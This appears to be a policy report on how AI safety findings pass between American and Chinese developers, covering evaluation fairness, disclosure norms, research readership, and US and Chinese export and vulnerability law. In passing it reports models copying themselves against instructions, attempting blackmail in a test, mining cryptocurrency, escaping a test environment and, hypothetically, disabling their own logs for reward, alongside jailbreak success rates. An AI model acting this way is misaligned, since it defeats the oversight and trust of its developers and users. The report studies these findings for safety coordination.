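Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke (2026) cites in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. When a developer publishes results from the same test for each new model, outsiders can use them to judge whether it responded to a warning, though any improvement could also result from the industry safety commitments that Chinese companies have made.

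### Were the evaluations fair?

A Chinese developer could raise several objections to these evaluations, and some of them have merit.

The American evaluators may have chosen comparisons that favored American models. CAISI compared R1, released in January 2025, with GPT-5, released seven months later. It left out Grok, which, as MeriTalk pointed out, has itself produced misinformation and hateful language. Including more American models might have narrowed the gap. But CAISI also tested V3.1, which was newer than GPT-5, and an open-weight American model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek also chose a comparison that favored its own model, likening R1's safety to that of a GPT-4o version that was 16 months old when the *Nature* paper appeared.

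The more substantial objection is that CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service. DeepSeek reported that its filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent, so CAISI's result is a poor guide to what a user of DeepSeek's website would encounter. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the evaluators tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without any. CAISI explained that this matched how the public would use each model, since someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no filter with it. It also acknowledged that tests through the developers' own services might give different results.

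Comparing a bare model with a filtered one is an unfair way to judge how well DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse. But the bare model is the right one to test for what an attacker can do, and even those results understate the danger, because a person who holds the weights can remove the refusals altogether. That objection about fairness is harder to sustain for V4 Pro. In the FAR.AI test, Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service for programmers and still succeeded nearly every time, so any filter on that service did not stop them.

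CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to promote American products, so Chinese developers had good reason to distrust the way the results were presented. They had less reason to distrust the measurements. CAISI later reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not help American companies. It also said it had fixed its set of capability benchmarks in advance. Most importantly, evaluators with no stake in American trade policy found the same weakness, as did DeepSeek. The framing may still have done harm, because an engineer who wants her managers to delay a release will find it harder to argue from a document that calls her company's products a danger to another country.

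### Did anyone tell the developers first?

No Western evaluator is known to have sent DeepSeek or Alibaba a safety finding before publishing it. METR is the most explicit about its dealings with developers. In *Evaluation reports*, it labels its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2023 "Partnership" and its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". METR ran the Chinese models on other companies' servers, so it needed nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba. CAISI also needed nothing from the developers, because it got its copies from Hugging Face. Its published accounts mention no contact with DeepSeek or Z.ai.

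This is a side effect of open weights. An evaluator who wants early access to a closed American model has to talk to its developer, and so has a contact there when it finds a safety failure. It doesn't need to contact the developer of a Chinese model that it can simply download.

FAR.AI's rule is to tell the developer about a flaw when the developer can still repair it, and otherwise to inform the public. Struppek and colleagues regarded the flaws in released open-weight models as beyond repair, and did not say whether they had written to DeepSeek. They were right about copies that people had already downloaded, but DeepSeek could still have blocked the jailbreak on its own service, and it had another version of V4 Pro to release in August.

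## Is Chinese-language safety research read in the West?

Chinese researchers publish much of their technical work on AI safety in English, but American researchers cite Chinese science far less than Chinese researchers cite American science. Standards, official warnings and test results from government-affiliated bodies often appear only in Chinese, and most English readers learn of them from a few translators.

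### What appears in which language

Chinese scientists often post technical papers in English on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. The Fudan, ROME and Shanghai AI Laboratory papers were all in English. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a large share of them.

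The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of safety research. The figures in ETO's *AI safety* cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024:

| Country of at least one author | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
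| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |

These are estimates, because a machine learning model picks out the articles and sometimes picks the wrong ones. ETO also says in *Still a drop in the bucket* that its data omit articles published only in Chinese, and nobody is known to have counted those.

Chinese institutions publish in both Chinese and English when they want foreign readers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a Chinese and a Cambridge researcher co-led, came out in both languages the same month. Standards and test reports for Chinese companies have no foreign audience, so their publishers have little reason to pay for a translation.

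### Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

Joint papers are a fair measure of early contact because co-authors learn of a result before anyone else. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it was still the largest in 2022, their last complete year of data. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

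The partnership has probably weakened since. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before a period of "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that, across 74 fields of technology, the share of China's research collaborations involving Americans fell from over half to a quarter over the past decade. Neither finding is specific to safety.

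Citations roughly show who reads whom. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared citations and joint papers in almost two million AI articles with the numbers expected if countries of the same size and connectedness had paired up at random. American and Chinese researchers cited each other and wrote papers together less than expected, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021 even though the raw numbers rose.

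That study added the two directions of citation together. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated them, using 39 million papers from all the sciences. Chinese researchers had a far stronger tendency to cite American work than Americans had to cite Chinese work, and the Americans showed almost none. These tendencies are adjusted for how much each country publishes, so the result does not mean that Americans never cite Chinese papers.

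Language cannot explain all of this, because the gap also appears at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose papers are in English. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese papers made up 34 per cent of their sample but only 9 per cent of American citations. American papers made up 60 per cent of the sample but only 34 per cent of Chinese citations. Each side therefore cited the other less than its share of papers would suggest, especially the Americans. The comparison is weak, though, because missing information about authors and other exclusions cut the sample from 9,460 papers to 1,792, and the cited papers could date from earlier years, when China published less. Researchers in the two countries also worked on different topics. For example, tracking people in video was popular in China, while many Americans avoided it on ethical grounds.

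Some evidence points the other way. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) found that Chinese researchers favour domestic work no more than researchers in other major scientific countries do, and that this preference is declining. This makes it harder to dismiss China's citation counts as Chinese authors citing one another, but it isn't evidence that Americans read Chinese work. ETO's averages are more encouraging, since Chinese safety articles in English attract about as many citations as British and German ones. Those citations may come largely from China, however, and engineers may use a paper without citing it.

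### Readers and translators

Chinese readers follow Western discussion of AI safety closely. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found more than 60 mainland Chinese pieces about just four Western essays. When Dario Amodei published one of them in January 2026, a popular account on the messaging service WeChat summarised it the next day, and the essay's total Chinese readership was probably over a million. Editors often cut passages that name China as a threat. One financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph about the Chinese Communist Party. Editors left the arguments about dangerous AI alone, which suggests that a technical warning would get through more or less intact.

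Chinese officials read Western research too. A slide presentation by government-affiliated authors, translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, cited a German research centre's work on jailbreaks and an international list of the worst security flaws in language models.

Chinese researchers read safety work in English, but few Americans in the field read Chinese. Even a scholarly survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), left out everything not in English "due to a lack of translation capability".

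Only a few people fill this gap. Concordia AI's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarises Chinese regulation, safety tests and technical papers. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight bylined posts listed from May to October 2026, five of them with Erik Lindblad. Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor at George Washington University, produces the ChinAI newsletter "(sometimes) weekly". His readers vote on what he should translate, and those who can afford it pay voluntarily. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, publishes a fortnightly bulletin.

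Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, has published translations of Chinese policy documents. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, does slower and deeper work from Chinese sources. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) was the first comprehensive account of CnAISDA, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It appeared four months after the association's launch.

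These projects also share people. Wagner helped compile a reading list on China and AI with Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and two others. They thanked Oliver Guest, Carnegie's co-author, and Ding for comments on it. People in such a small group can easily check each other's work, but they are likely to watch the same sources. If two or three of them changed jobs, much of the regular English coverage could stop.

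### A Chinese test of coding models

Chinese test results can take a long time to appear in English. In July 2025, for example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, assessed 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk and nine medium risk.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, non-experts obtained working attack code from the models in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks. The results were relevant to the United States because anyone there could download these models and American developers were training their own coding models.

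CAICT published the full results in a 58-page Chinese-language report on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI published a summary within weeks. Ding's full translation came out in early 2026, with ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. By June 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) had brought the results to an English-language academic conference.

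The first detailed English account appeared about five months after the tests. CAICT caused most of the delay, and translation added a few weeks. A developer of closed models could still have used the results by then, but no American developer is known to have done so.

In the summer of 2025, Ding himself reviewed Chinese safety tests and concluded that CAICT's had narrowed to focus largely on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He later wrote that this was wrong and that he had overlooked CAICT's coding assessments. Language was not the problem, since he reads Chinese and was looking for this kind of material.

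CAICT also withheld details that a translation cannot supply. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent under attack, but did not name the model. Ding found that most of the report's results were anonymous. An American company using several Chinese models would not know which one to worry about.

### Has machine translation removed the barrier?

Anyone who has the CAICT report can now get a readable English translation from an AI model in minutes, so language is no longer much of a barrier. But readers first have to know that the report exists and that it contains the figures on coding models.

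Titles can be misleading. In March 2026, China's Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, an AI agent that Chinese users have nicknamed the lobster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described the manual to English readers. Posts about the manual passed a million views on one Chinese social network, but an American searching translated headlines for AI risks could easily have mistaken it for advice on lobster farming. A more common difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English search for one may miss documents where translation software chose the other.

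A human translator can also notice mistakes that software would most likely reproduce. For example, the CAICT slides described a game between DeepSeek and ChatGPT as Chinese chess, and Ding pointed out that it was probably ordinary chess.

The alignment survey gave its excuse in 2025, when free translation tools were widely available. The researchers may not have trusted the tools for scholarly work, or may not have thought translation worth the trouble. An AI agent could now watch dozens of Chinese websites and translate whatever appears, which would be better than waiting for a newsletter. Someone would still have to set it up, choose the websites and pass the important results to an engineer.

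### Three other reasons for neglect

Not knowing where to look is probably the most important of these. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* says that Chinese rules are scattered across agencies and that there is more material than anyone can follow. As a result, it argues, people discussing international coordination often have an outdated picture of Chinese work. Documents in English are overlooked too. The World Internet Conference report reached arXiv only in November 2026, a year after its release, and the alarming passage in the ROME paper went largely unnoticed for over two months.

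Doubts about quality also keep readers away. Zhao and colleagues describe a prominent professor who publicly advised students to skip conference talks by Chinese authors, saying the talks would be hard to follow or poor. The forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* argued that Chinese scientists know which words will get a paper published in the West, and that Chinese safety forums mostly repeat Western ideas. That may be true of the forums, but it is a poor reason to ignore an experiment that others can repeat. Citation counts don't support a general dismissal either. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) found that China has the largest share of highly cited AI papers, although, as the paper warns, citations measure attention and not rigour.

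Some influential readers take the work seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered Shanghai AI Laboratory's large safety study in his newsletter, Import AI (*LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*), and described its findings as similar to those of Western laboratories. At least one senior person at Anthropic therefore knew of the study, in which Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself against instructions.

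The belief that Chinese AI safety means censorship has a factual basis. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined sample test questions that a key body behind a Chinese safety standard helped write. The questions check, for example, whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has acknowledged that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign tests focus on frontier risks.

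But the same institutions test for both kinds of risk, and often publish the results together. CAICT's November report contains the figures on attack code alongside a finding that an American developer could reasonably ignore, that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories". ChinAI's account of the report also describes a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1. A short, harmless-looking prompt about paths in a tree made the model reason endlessly. An attacker could use such a prompt to tie up a company's servers, so an American developer would have good reason to test it on its own reasoning models.

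## What may an American developer legally tell a Chinese one?

An American developer may legally tell a Chinese one about most safety findings. Publishing them is the safest way, since US export law restricts almost no public, unclassified information. Whether a private message is legal depends on how much technical detail it contains and whether the recipient is on a particular US government list. The law is much stricter about tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, and may stop a company from discussing them even with a foreign employee in its own office.

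### What counts as an export

The main rules are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as "information necessary" to develop or use an item the regulations cover. An AI model is software, so a method for training one can be technology, but a remark that a model behaved badly usually isn't, because nobody needs it to build the model. Information that doesn't meet the definition is outside the regulations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

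Explaining technology over the phone can count as an export, and so can letting a foreigner read source code on a screen. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same San Francisco office has exported it to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

But most exports need no licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive items, and anything else the regulations cover is classed as EAR99. An American company can usually send EAR99 information to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. The main exception is when it knows that the information will be used for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. CSET explains that being aware of a "high probability" of such use counts as knowledge, and that a company cannot protect itself by deliberately not finding out.

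### Publication and fundamental research

The regulations do not apply to unclassified information that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a paper on an open website meets this condition. The narrow exceptions, for some encryption software and for files used to make guns, have little to do with AI safety.

This exclusion applies even before publication. An author who intends to make a manuscript public may first send it to foreign co-authors, a journal's reviewers or researchers doing *fundamental research*, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. An American developer could therefore lawfully show a draft to a Chinese co-author weeks before the paper appears.

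Results of fundamental research are also outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. This exclusion no longer applies once a company decides to keep a result to itself, so a developer that holds back a finding to protect a product launch cannot then use the exclusion to send it privately to a Chinese competitor.

### What the Entity List changes

The Commerce Department added Zhipu (Z.ai) to its Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, that March. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually requires a licence to send a listed organisation anything the regulations cover, and reviews applications with a presumption of refusal. An American company therefore needs a licence to send Zhipu EAR99 information that it could freely email to another Chinese developer.

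The Entity List makes it legally easier to publish a safety finding than to share it privately with a listed company, even where a private warning would be safer. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in one of Zhipu's open models and works out how to retrain the model to remove it. She may legally post the method online, where attackers can also read about the flaw, but she would probably need a licence to send it privately to Zhipu.

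After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that, among other things, allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment. The department is not known to have issued a similar licence for Zhipu or the Beijing Academy.

Work on technical standards is another way to communicate with listed organisations. The Huawei listing had made American companies wary of joining standards meetings that Huawei attended, and the Bureau of Industry and Security came to regard any obstacle to American participation as a threat to national security. In July 2024 it exempted certain technology and software from the regulations when released for standards work, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards-related activity exemptions* (2024) notes that the exemption applies to all parties on the Entity List. The information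 must be EAR99 or only lightly controlled, with a few exceptions, and the standard must be published or intended for publication.

Standards work includes procedures for checking whether a product complies. An American developer and Zhipu could therefore write a common test for, say, whether an agent tampers with its logs, and exchange unpublished code while doing so. This would help with a hazard that both already recognise, but would be of little use for an urgent warning about one model, because such a warning is not part of writing a standard.

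Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is known to be on the Entity List. A careful lawyer would still check the current list and who owns the recipient. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on the list, but the Commerce Department suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027.

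Alibaba is, however, on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (ABC News, June 2026) reported that listed companies can't win US defence contracts. The listing doesn't prevent an American developer from sending Alibaba a warning. Alibaba and Baidu rejected the description. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that Chinese technology companies feared damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later. An American company's lawyers may also expect tougher sanctions and advise against starting a relationship.

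### Four kinds of message

| What the American developer sends | To a developer not on the Entity List | To Zhipu or the Beijing Academy |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | No licence | No licence |
| A private email about what a model did | No licence | No licence if it contains no "technology" |
| A private email about how to retrain the model | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Unpublished code for an ordinary safety test | Usually no licence | Licence, unless it is for standards work |
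| Detailed results of a bioweapons test | Often a licence | Licence |
| Classified results of a nuclear test | Illegal | Illegal |

*A published paper* is the simplest case. When Anthropic publicly disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, Zhipu was free to read about it. But a report does not count as published if its author shares it only with selected companies or requires readers to keep it confidential, and those are the usual ways of handling a finding that attackers could misuse.

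A private email may contain both free and restricted information. In the hypothetical case from the first section, Company A's coding agent has learnt to switch off its log. If the company writes only that this happened on long jobs and that others should check their own agents, it is probably not sending technology. Adding the reward that caused the problem and how to retrain the agent would probably count as sending technology. Company B in Hangzhou could normally receive either version without a licence, provided it was not on the Entity List and Company A had no reason to suspect a forbidden purpose. So the lawyers who spent six weeks seeking official advice were probably more careful than the law required.

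*The code of a safety test* is software, and publishing it normally takes it out of the regulations. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, used the published code of MASK, the American honesty test. Unpublished code needs more checking, especially if the test makes a model attack computers, because the list of sensitive items includes some hacking tools. The controls on know-how for such tools exempt reports of a flaw sent to whoever is responsible for repairing it, but that exemption doesn't remove the separate licence requirement for companies on the Entity List.

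*A bioweapons or nuclear evaluation* is the hardest case.

### Biological tests

Testers who check a model for biological dangers may give it multistep tasks, such as designing a pathogen's genetic sequence and writing a matching laboratory protocol. They also record how easily a jailbreak gets around its refusals. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that the questions, the answers and the final report may all contain export-controlled information.

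Two sets of rules apply. The Export Administration Regulations cover unpublished information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover agents designed or modified for military use, and require permission for nearly every disclosure to a foreigner. Both exclude public information, but confidential test results generally don't qualify as public. A model trained entirely on public material may also combine it into new information that the law controls.

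Just Security described tests by the Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, in which publicly available models appeared to produce export-controlled information in response to plain questions, without any jailbreak. The tests showed only that this was possible, and nobody built the items described to confirm that the answers were right.

These rules already hinder cooperation between allies. An American tester who sends such results to a British colleague in California may be exporting them to Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. The Commerce Department's rules let companies send some biological information without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, so this exemption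 does not cover Chinese developers.

American testers must also consider a separate ban on services that "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should not violate this ban, but they want the government to confirm this, because researchers may otherwise avoid the work for fear of prison. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

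An American developer could still publish the bare conclusion that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A Chinese developer would then know to run its own tests, but not what to ask the model, which is the part that takes expert knowledge.

### Nuclear tests and classified information

*Classified information* is information the government keeps secret because its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and giving it to a Chinese company is a crime. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it. Testers who get such information out of a model may therefore have secret information in their possession.

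In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration to build a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Experts have to decide which questions would help a weapon-maker, and the officials best placed to decide this know how the weapons work. A foreign developer that received the filter could submit thousands of questions and learn from which ones it flagged what worries American weapons experts. Anthropic planned to share its general approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which is very different from handing over the filter or the expert knowledge behind it. Sharing even unclassified nuclear information may require permission under the Energy Department's export rules.

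Secrecy may also keep a developer from learning about its own model. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified government assessments of advanced AI. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) noted that officials will share the results with developers only "as appropriate", and that the order sets no deadlines for responding. If officials find a hazard first, the developer may see little of the evidence, and it couldn't send the classified parts to a Chinese developer.

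### Controls on chips and model weights

For years, US export controls on AI were almost entirely about chips. A ban on selling advanced processors to a Chinese company does not prevent anyone from warning it about a misbehaving agent. But the ban makes Chinese AI developers look like a legal risk, and an employee who wants to contact one may have to persuade a compliance department that the message is unrelated to the controls. A useful warning could also spare the Chinese company a month of failed training and so give it more use of its chips. The American company may not want to explain that to officials who are trying to limit China's computing power.

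The Biden administration tried to extend the controls to models with its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. Reason reported that the rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Yet the official text of the regulations still contained a provision on model weights in August 2026, which is one reason lawyers hesitate to give a quick answer. In any case, the rule was about exporting weights, and a description of a model's bad behaviour doesn't contain any.

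### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

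A safety finding had led to the order. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. After two weeks, the Commerce Department allowed selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after the original order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

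The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The department's best reply may be that a competitor could use the answers for distillation, training its own model to imitate the original. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can, with difficulty, work out the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the idea that using a model over the internet is an export.

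The order applied to the models and did not mention reports about their behaviour, so an Anthropic employee could still have told DeepSeek about a fault in Mythos, subject to the usual rules. Sending evidence of the fault might have been harder. Rozenshtein argues that a model's output could be "technology" if it contains information needed for a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. On this theory, a plain statement that Mythos had escaped a test environment would be lawful, but the log of how it did so, which the recipient would want in order to check the claim, might need a licence.

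The order also showed how quickly a company's legal position can change. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation, so legal advice could be out of date the same day it was given.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June controls turned the government's voluntary scheme for testing new models into licensing in practice. The scheme's terms were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has good reason to avoid unexplained contact with a Chinese competitor, even when that contact is legal.

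### Caution beyond the law

A company's lawyers have little to gain from approving a warning. If it prevents an accident in Hangzhou, few people will know, but if it contains controlled technology, the company may face civil or criminal penalties. The lawyers can ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion, but that takes time and draws official attention to the company's contact with the Chinese developer. The easier advice is therefore to remove the training details or wait for a public report, even where no licence is required.

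Companies also impose their own restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using its services, wherever they operated. OpenAI and Google do not offer their main AI services in mainland China. These rules apply to customers, so they don't forbid anyone from sending a Chinese developer a warning. But a Chinese developer without an account won't receive security notices meant for customers and has no customer representative to ask for details. If Anthropic warned DeepSeek about a fault in Claude, DeepSeek's engineers would have to break Anthropic's terms of service to test the model themselves.

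## What may a Chinese developer legally tell an American one?

A Chinese developer may publish most safety findings and usually describe its own model's misbehaviour to an American company in private. Chinese law is much stricter about unpatched software flaws, which the finder generally may not disclose abroad to anyone except the product's maker. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would also restrict sharing some unpublished technical methods.

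### Software flaws

China's rules on software vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, giving the affected versions, the technical details and the likely harm. The ministry passes the report to a police-run notification centre and to the national computer emergency team.

Under other provisions, the finder of an undisclosed flaw may not give details of it to a foreign organisation or person, unless that party makes the product. The finder also may not normally publish the flaw before a fix exists, or distribute programs designed to exploit it.

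The exception for makers is of limited use when a Chinese product and an American one may share a flaw. Suppose an engineer at Alibaba finds a flaw in the software that runs Alibaba's agents and suspects that Google's agents have the same one. The exception lets her tell Google about a flaw in Google's product, but not about the undisclosed flaw in Alibaba's, because Google did not make that product. She would have to wait until Alibaba has published a repair or first confirm the flaw in Google's product, which is hard because Google's model is closed and not offered in mainland China.

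It is unclear which AI safety findings these rules cover. They apply to "network products", including software, and officials wrote them before chatbots were common. A programming error that lets an attacker take over an agent plainly counts as a security vulnerability. A jailbreak might, and a cautious lawyer would assume that it does. If an agent switches off its own log because training rewarded it for speed, no attacker is involved, so the fault looks more like a defect in behaviour than a security vulnerability.

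Even a lawful warning can get the sender into trouble. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a large share of the world's business software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The exception for makers allowed this. The following month the industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese engineer who remembers that case would probably inform the ministry before writing to an American company, or at the same time.

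The 48-hour rule also affects warnings from American developers to Chinese ones. If Anthropic privately told Alibaba about a security flaw in Qwen, Alibaba would have to report it to the ministry within two days. If the same attack worked on Claude, Chinese officials might have the details before Anthropic had fixed its own model.

### Reports of incidents

Since 1 November 2025, most companies that run networks in China have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. The duty applies to incidents that reach a set level of harm, such as a leak of a million people's personal data or direct losses of five million yuan (about $700,000).

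Few safety findings would reach those levels. Alibaba's ROME agent wasted some computing power mining cryptocurrency, but the published account gives no sign of losses on that scale. A test in which a model only tries to do harm does not count.

The 2023 rules for generative AI services also require a company that finds its public service producing illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These rules do not apply to a model that the company is still developing and has not offered to the public in China. The Cybersecurity Law has had an article on AI since January 2026, but the article sets no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Parliament has a general AI law on its work plan but has not published a draft.

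So a Chinese developer could find something alarming before release and have no clear duty to tell even its own government. If it did report a finding, nothing in these rules requires officials to pass it abroad. The generative AI rules weigh against doing so, because they require officials who inspect a service to keep the company's commercial secrets confidential. The national emergency team does exchange technical alerts with foreign counterparts, and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 could carry a report if the Chinese government chose to send one.

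### State secrets and data

Under China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, a test result becomes a state secret only if somebody with the authority to classify it does so, however alarming it is. This could happen if a developer ran the test for a ministry or the armed forces, or used classified material to write the questions. The revised law also protects "work secrets", which are unclassified matters that would do some harm if a state body leaked them. An unpublished result at a government institute such as CAICT could be a work secret.

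Sharing a document can be illegal even if it isn't marked secret. China's counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, also covers illegally giving foreigners documents or data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define closely. A lawyer would worry far more about sharing a result on attacks against power grids than one on a model that flatters its users.

Data law mostly affects the evidence attached to a warning. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and "core data", the most sensitive category, faces stricter limits. Under rules from March 2024, a company need not seek this assessment unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. An ordinary record of an agent's actions in a test is unlikely to count as important data. Records of real users' conversations are personal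 information, so privacy law applies, and a developer would do better to reproduce the fault with invented users and send that record.

A separate provision bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. CAISI is not a law enforcement agency, but its parent department enforces export controls, so a Chinese company would have reason to get legal advice before sending CAISI files.

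### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final list by early December.

The magazine writer Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) went through the proposed thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The table combines these thresholds with the two hacking technologies that the commerce ministry's spokesperson named, as Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

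| Technology | Export banned | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on important data; core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Among others, technology for reliably splitting a job into 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 or more agents, or choosing among 200 or more outside tools |
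| Computing clusters | None | Certain technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

A Chinese company may not export a banned technology, and needs a licence to export a restricted one. Under China's existing regulations on technology trade, officials have up to 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may negotiate with the foreign party, and another 15 to approve the resulting contract. The two steps could take nine weeks, and the hypothetical Company B had only six before it published its weights.

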